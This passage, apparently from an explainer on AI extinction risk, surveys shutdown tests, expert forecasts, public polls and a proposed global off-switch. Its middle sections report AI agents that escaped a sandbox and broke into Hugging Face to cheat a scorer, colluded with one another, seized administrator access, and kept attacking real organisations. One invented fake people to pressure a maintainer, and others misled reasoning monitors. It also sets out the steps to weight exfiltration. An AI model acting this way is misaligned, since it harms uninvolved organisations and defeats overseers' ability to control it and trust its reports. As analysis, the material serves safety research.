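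*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the scenario as a simulation. After Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a British government evaluation in July 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

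Observing models in ordinary use avoids part of the problem, because a model has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment as well as fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which testers search for bad behaviour. But monitoring usually relies on a second AI that reads the first one's actions and reasoning, and UK AISI found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

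### From tested models to a superintelligence

Shutdown tests measure how often a particular model resists shutdown given specific instructions, tools and circumstances. The results are useful to an operator whose system resembles the one tested. A single well-documented case of resistance also refutes the claim that language models always stop when told to.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too, but he denies that this supports the claim that they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The models Palisade tested could cause no significant harm by finishing a maths test, and a model that ignores an interruption in that setting might still stop if it understood that people's lives depended on it. Most of the resistance that continued despite an explicit instruction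 to allow shutdown came from Grok 4, and Thorstad regards many of the results from the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance.

More capable AIs could resist shutdown more or less often than the ones tested. They should be better at working out what an ambiguous order means, which would prevent the kind of failure Google DeepMind found. They should also be better at planning, and so at noticing when shutdown would interfere with a long project. None of these experiments shows which effect would be larger in a superintelligence.

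Good results from today's models also could not resolve MIRI's worry about an AI that hides its intentions until it can take over. Researchers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to take over, and a model that recognised a staged one could behave well until the test ended.

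## Incidents in which AI systems acted outside human control

Several times in 2026, AI models attacked real organisations' computers without being asked to. Most of the confirmed cases happened during tests of hacking ability. Developers switch off many of the usual safeguards for these tests because they cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

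Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's monitoring caught the attack, using language models to separate real threats from false alarms. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models people download. Hugging Face did not yet know which AI was responsible.

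Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The models were in a sandbox with no direct internet access. They found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

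Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an internal software store as a message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

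The test gave the agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Some agents recruited others to deliberately end their own runs so that the rest could learn something about the scorer. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. It also shows that a group of agents can keep pursuing a goal after some of them stop, so an operator may have to stop them all.

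### From the first warning to the shutdown

The break-in lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The behaviour that led to it had begun much earlier. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first notes between agents to May. Some agents reached the internet on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access around that time.

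On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents then overloaded the software store, which failed on 4 July. Responders discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt the store and removed the access the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

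The alarm that led to the shutdown came on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had gone public three days earlier. In its first statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is accurate for the attack on OpenAI, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the attack on its own network. OpenAI connected the two attacks on 20 July, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

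The alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 29 July, they found another version of the model still in use and shut that down too.

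OpenAI reported no resistance to the shutdown and no attempt by the agents to copy their own weights. The agents had acted against OpenAI's wishes for weeks, which was a serious failure of supervision. It was not a lasting loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop them once it decided to.

The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried to use to investigate the attack refused to analyse the attack records, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. An open-weight model helped the defence in this case, although such models make any off-switch harder to enforce.

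### What remains disputed

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full assessment of its response. METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. But almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, and the agreement excluded from their review OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and the extent of the damage. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the introduction republished by beSpacific. Forlini noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

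OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents, but its own findings suggest that chance was not the only cause. In training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not meant to access, and they sometimes earned a reward for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during training.

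OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its products would have made such an attack much less likely. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products. This result is more reassuring about OpenAI's products than about research models, which often run without those safeguards and may be more capable than anything on sale.

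### Cases that came to light afterwards

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the break-in as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation from start to finish, though it was not the first to happen. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, with the earliest case in April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August it found a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed.

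Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests run by Irregular, a security company, had left them connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

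Anthropic at first regarded these cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and it usually kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it continued in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

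UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the British government's testers deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and ended all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

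On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed another case from Irregular's misconfigured tests, in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for its fictional target.

The organisations responsible have confirmed that the models attacked real systems in all these cases. The models' beliefs at the time are inferred from their written reasoning and from reruns, and UK AISI calls its own evidence on this mixed. Outside confirmation is uneven. Hugging Face's records support OpenAI's account of the main break-in, whereas OpenAI's account of the website case relies on Irregular's investigation. METR has agreed to investigate all four Claude incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the attacks.

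### The Kiro outage

An agent can also cause damage while doing its assigned job on a system it has permission to change. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's cloud services went down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

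Amazon attributed the outage to user error, not AI error. It said an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It added that the outage affected only a cost-tracking service in one region of mainland China.

Both accounts can be true, since a person can grant too much access and an agent can then use it badly. Nobody reported that Kiro evaded a restriction or resisted an order to stop. Switching it off after the deletion would not have restored the service, so an off-switch does little against this kind of accident. Tighter permissions, or requiring a second person to approve any deletion, would have helped more.

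### Whether a model could put itself beyond reach

In the Hugging Face and Claude incidents, the developers still controlled the computers that ran the models. To escape permanently, a model would have to copy its weights elsewhere, find enough chips to run them, and keep running without anyone tracing it.

The size of the weights is one obstacle to copying a model. One of the private files that OpenAI's agents took was 731 megabytes. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take up a terabyte, about 1,400 times as much. Copying it over a connection that carried 100 million bits a second would take about 22 hours. Defenders would have a chance to notice the transfer in that time, but only if they were watching outgoing traffic.

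Researchers have tested some of the steps separately. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University told two open-weight models to replicate themselves. One produced a working copy in five of ten attempts and the other in nine. The models already had their own weights and suitable hardware, so they did not have to steal anything. RepliBench, a set of tests that UK AISI published in 2025, covered more of the process. In 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models tested had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models could rent servers and copy weights from poorly protected computers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last.

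Newer models are better at getting around such obstacles. When Mythos 5 needed an account for its malicious program, it tried and failed to pay for a phone number, then found a free email provider that let it register without one.

AI models' hacking ability has risen quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, UK AISI reported. In December, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a much harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated fault halted the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*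 (2026).

The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took only 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

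AI systems are still limited in what they can hack and where they can run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category. A frontier model that broke into a company network would also often be unable to run there, since few such networks have the necessary chips.

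A model that fails the hardest test can still be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, yet some of its agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, using methods that the research model's agents had worked out. Real networks are often less secure than this simulated one, and the Claude models got into some of their targets through faults as basic as weak passwords.

### Successful shutdowns and slow detection

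The incidents give some support to the view that ordinary security is enough. Hugging Face closed the flaw, OpenAI stopped its tests, UK AISI ended its runs within an hour, and one cautious maintainer defeated Mythos 5's most serious attempt. No other company or country had to switch anything off. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

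But people can stop an attack only if they notice it. The table uses data from OpenAI, UK AISI and Anthropic to show how long each took to discover what the models in its own tests had done.

| Case | Began | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| UK AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July | about 3 months |
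| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | about 7 months |

Anthropic reported no human intervention while its models were attacking, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. People therefore used ordinary means to end the cases they noticed in time, and the others ended without intervention. There may also be cases that nobody has found. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe, which makes a large number of undiscovered cases at that company less likely.

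The time available to react is also shrinking. On 19 July, OpenAI made its first shutdowns more than five and a half hours after the alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took less time, though it had a head start and faced no defenders. If a model used those hours to copy its weights to other people's computers, stopping it would require an emergency shutdown rather than a kill switch.

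The evidence so far supports faster detection and better kill switches more clearly than it supports a global off-switch, because in each case the organisation running the models could still stop them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. It now aims to alert them within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and it is building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds. The incidents have also prompted proposed laws on emergency shutdown.

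The monitors are usually AI models too, and the model they watch can mislead them. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its incidents. Those that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led them to mistake the real internet for a simulation.

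## Expert surveys and forecasts of human extinction from AI

AI has never come close to wiping out humanity, so any estimate of the probability that it will is a matter of judgement. People in the field call this probability p(doom), short for "probability of doom", though some use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean humanity's permanent loss of power or a civilisation-wide catastrophe.

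### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 each to take part. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%).

Some respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The table uses data from Grace and colleagues.

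| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

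The answers are also inconsistent. The median probability that losing control of AI would end humanity was twice the median probability that AI advances would do so in any way. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of those ways. A 2022 survey found the same gap. Different people answered each version of the question, but chance is unlikely to explain the same gap in both years. Perhaps mentioning control made a disaster easier to imagine.

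For another question, respondents assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. On the three direct questions, 41% to 51% gave at least 10%. Even so, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

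Only 15% of the researchers invited responded, so their views could differ a lot from those of the whole group. If 41% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on what the nonrespondents thought. Neither extreme is likely. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting worried people in particular, and they found no sign of a large bias. But at least one prominent researcher, Thomas Dietterich, declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

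AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is somewhat reassuring, but all four asked for a percentage without giving examples of other small risks. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave far lower estimates of existential risk from AI after seeing example odds of unlikely events. The graduates' answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers.

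### Newer surveys of specialists

The 2023 survey took place before the attacks and shutdown tests of 2025 and 2026, so its medians reflect earlier opinion. Later surveys have mostly used different questions, so any change in opinion is hard to measure.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains some of the scepticism. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, which could produce the same pattern.

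A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and reached a more sceptical conclusion. Karanam summarised it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as "Our survey suggests not". This need not contradict the 2023 results, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) reported a study in which experts assessed 24 categories of AI risk. They judged five of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes even if people adopted pragmatic precautions over the next five years. These outcomes included financial harm and authoritarian takeover, so the figures are not estimates of extinction risk.

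More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in November favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted towards caution since then, but the two surveys had different respondents and differently worded questions.

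### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together to compare specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants argued for months and exchanged millions of words, but the two sides moved little closer together. Those most and least worried about AI made similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators, so events over a few years could not easily show who was right about the longer term.

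The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 near-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the median superforecaster had expected in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030. The institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on near-term questions and forecasts of extinction.

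AI researchers made similar mistakes in 2023. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. About three years later, in November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

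Underestimating AI progress does not mean that these forecasters underestimated the danger by the same amount. A forecast of extinction combines two judgements:

chance of extinction = chance that superintelligence arrives × chance that it then ends humanity

A superforecaster could have reached 0.4% by giving superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 1% chance of ending humanity if it did. Being certain that it would arrive by then would raise the forecast only to 1%. To reach 10%, the forecaster would also have to raise the estimated chance that superintelligence, once here, would end humanity. Faster progress might justify raising that estimate somewhat, because it leaves less time for safety research, but the accuracy of forecasts about mathematics is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

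The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. *Introducing LEAP* reports that its members gave an average 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave an average 28% chance to a slow scenario. A commenter argued that the institute had seriously misreported the answers to this question, so these percentages should be read with some caution.

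### What individual researchers have said

Well-known researchers disagree even more than the tournament's two groups, partly because the researchers are answering different questions. The percentages in the table come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2024 | 99.9% | AI wipes out humanity within a hundred years |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
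| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | 20% | AI turns out to be catastrophic |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction within 30 years |
| Yann LeCun | By 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity, which he considers less likely than an asteroid doing so |

Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, gave different probabilities for different outcomes in a 2023 post. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI at 20%. Lists of p(doom) figures usually quote only his 46% estimate for a ruined future, which also includes outcomes in which nobody is killed and AI does not take over.

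Some recent warnings concern much shorter periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade was greater than 10% (Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). CBS News (2026) reported that a colleague had recently resigned over similar concerns. Other prominent researchers supported Hubinger's warning, including Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

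In November Christiano went further, telling an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He did not give a percentage, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, that will be evidence against his view, but only weak evidence if by "high" he meant something like 20%.

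### Warnings from inside the companies

Employees of AI companies can see models that outside forecasters cannot. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier development. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

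The signatories were worried mainly about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. This is better evidence than a remark in an interview, because a company has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors. But writing code is only part of research, and the figure doesn't directly measure the chance of losing control of AI.

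On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that, in internal tests, were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher said models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Several employees also thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

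OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Outsiders also cannot examine the models. Still, neither company's published response denied that the problem existed, and employees who own shares could lose money if their employer stopped releasing models. The sources' testimony is fairly good evidence that control is a serious problem inside these companies. It is weaker evidence about extinction, since the people who built a model may know little more than anyone else about whether a future one could defeat humanity.

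### Public opinion

In September 2026, a Politico poll found that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) the same week. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

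Far fewer people had called extinction likely a few months earlier. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, in which 27% called it likely and only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. Wording probably explains much of the difference between the two polls on extinction, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. But some may also have changed their minds after the attack on Hugging Face in July and Hubinger's warning in September.

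YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better measure of change. The share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. If worsening evidence about AI were the only cause, we would expect concern to rise somewhat in both groups, so politics probably played a part.

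*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A government can use such polls to judge whether voters would accept restrictions, but they are poor evidence about the danger itself, since few respondents have any special knowledge of it.

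### Whether governments should use the estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Extinction from AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that too weak a basis for burdensome restrictions on other people.

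Forecasts of extinction are hard to test, even when the forecasters have a good record on ordinary questions. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction this century a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, the result will only slightly favour the second forecaster, who gave survival a 99% chance against the first's 90%, a ratio of 1.1.

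Agreement among forecasters is not much help either, unless they reached their views independently. Kauk put the first question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers varied far less than the human researchers' did, but Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published surveys. People who attend the same events may also hold similar views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a similar question fell between 40% and 60% at a public event about AI risk at Harvard. Much of the difference from the 5% median among AI researchers is probably due to who chose to attend.

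Grace and colleagues accept that experts' forecasts are unreliable, but argue that "educated guesses are what we must all rely on". A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and if it does nothing, it is in effect treating the risk as small. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is high or negligible. Better detection of AI incidents, for example, would be useful even if extinction were impossible.

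That advice does not settle whether to adopt an expensive measure such as a halt, which might be worthwhile at a 10% risk but not at a 0.01% risk. A large share of the specialists who answered the surveys put the probability of extinction at 10% or more, which gives a government good reason not to treat extinction as a fringe concern. But the surveys do not establish whether the true figure is nearer 0.4% or 10%. A government whose decision depends on that difference has to judge the arguments and evidence behind the estimates for itself.

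## The case for a global off-switch and how it would work

A government that cannot tell whether the chance of extinction is nearer 0.4% or 10% can still prepare for the higher figure. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to prepare by building a global off-switch. Both work in MIRI's technical governance team and favour a halt, but they accept that there is too little agreement and political will for one. They therefore mainly ask humanity to "preserve the option to halt".

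### Building first and deciding later

Governments could build the switch without committing to use it. While companies kept developing new models, governments could register chips, train inspectors and settle who gives the order to stop. Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. They also hope for support from people who do not fear misalignment, since the same inspectors could help keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

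They want governments to start building the infrastructure now. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of their paper warns that this could take years. Governments that waited until they agreed on a halt might then be unable to carry it out for years.

Waiting could also make a halt infeasible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the spread of AI chips makes them harder to track. Governments that come to see AI as strategically vital may build secret data centres, which probably did not exist in 2025. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, limits on training are no longer enough, and inspectors must also control who runs it.

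Political support has grown since 2025. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the slowdown that the heads of AI companies backed in September. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. A slowdown is much less than a halt, but countries that agreed to one would want to check that their rivals were also slowing down, which would require many of the same registers and inspectors as a halt.

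### Why one country could not stop alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A single company that stopped would presumably gain even less time, because it has competitors at home.

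These estimates, made in 2025, are of how long it would take to reach the existing frontier. Nobody knows how far beyond that superintelligence is. But MIRI expects a superintelligence built with present methods to be deadly no matter who builds it. If MIRI is right, a halt that leaves out even one capable developer would only delay the disaster.

Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States might stop first and use its lead to negotiate. Even a six-month lead could be useful. Stopping would be expensive, so it would show other countries that the US government took the danger seriously. The plan fails if the negotiations last longer than the lead.

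### From emergency response to moratorium

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into stages. If it began with an emergency, such as a misaligned AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control and was trying to gain power, the first stage would be to contain the immediate danger. Governments could skip this stage by halting before any emergency occurred.

The next stage would be a pause of months or years, in which governments would use their control over chips to stop dangerous work while they negotiated a more durable agreement. The last stage would be a moratorium that could continue for decades. Narrow AI for biology and medicine could carry on throughout.

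Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the moratorium. Researchers might need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and broad agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also want protection against misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop the superintelligence. These conditions are demanding, and Yampolskiy's view implies that nobody could ever meet them.

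In May 2025 the switch was still more of a research programme than a design. Barnett and Scher listed about 400 open questions, including who should be able to give the order and how many false alarms would be acceptable. They noted that people interpret evidence of danger very differently, so an event that alarms one government may not alarm another. They proposed several levels, with halts of different lengths and scope, to make the switch useful in less extreme cases.

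### Four possible futures

Barnett and Scher compare the off-switch with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Under a light-touch approach, governments leave most decisions to companies, much as they did in 2025. Under a threat of sabotage, rival powers hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of the risks.

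| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and they depend heavily on MIRI's view that alignment is very hard. Someone who expected the US government to succeed in aligning a superintelligence would not rate the national project's risk of losing control as high.

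The comparison also makes the off-switch look better than it should, because its low ratings assume that the halt works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately as a drawback. A failed attempt could leave the world in one of the other futures, possibly with less trust between countries. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the real future will probably be a mixture. For example, sabotage deters only countries that can see each other's projects, and rivals that arranged to share that information would already have built part of an off-switch.

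### When building the switch would pay

Whether the switch is worth building depends on how much danger it would remove, as well as on how much danger there is. Building it pays if:

probability of catastrophe × share of it the switch removes > risks and costs the switch adds

Suppose there is a 4% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the switch would cut that risk by a quarter, to 3%. If the catastrophe were extinction, that reduction would be equivalent to saving about 80 million of the world's eight billion people, without counting future generations.

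Removing a quarter of the risk is harder than it may sound. It could require, for example, a 50% chance that governments finish the switch and use it in time, and then a 50% chance that the halt holds until researchers find a safe method.

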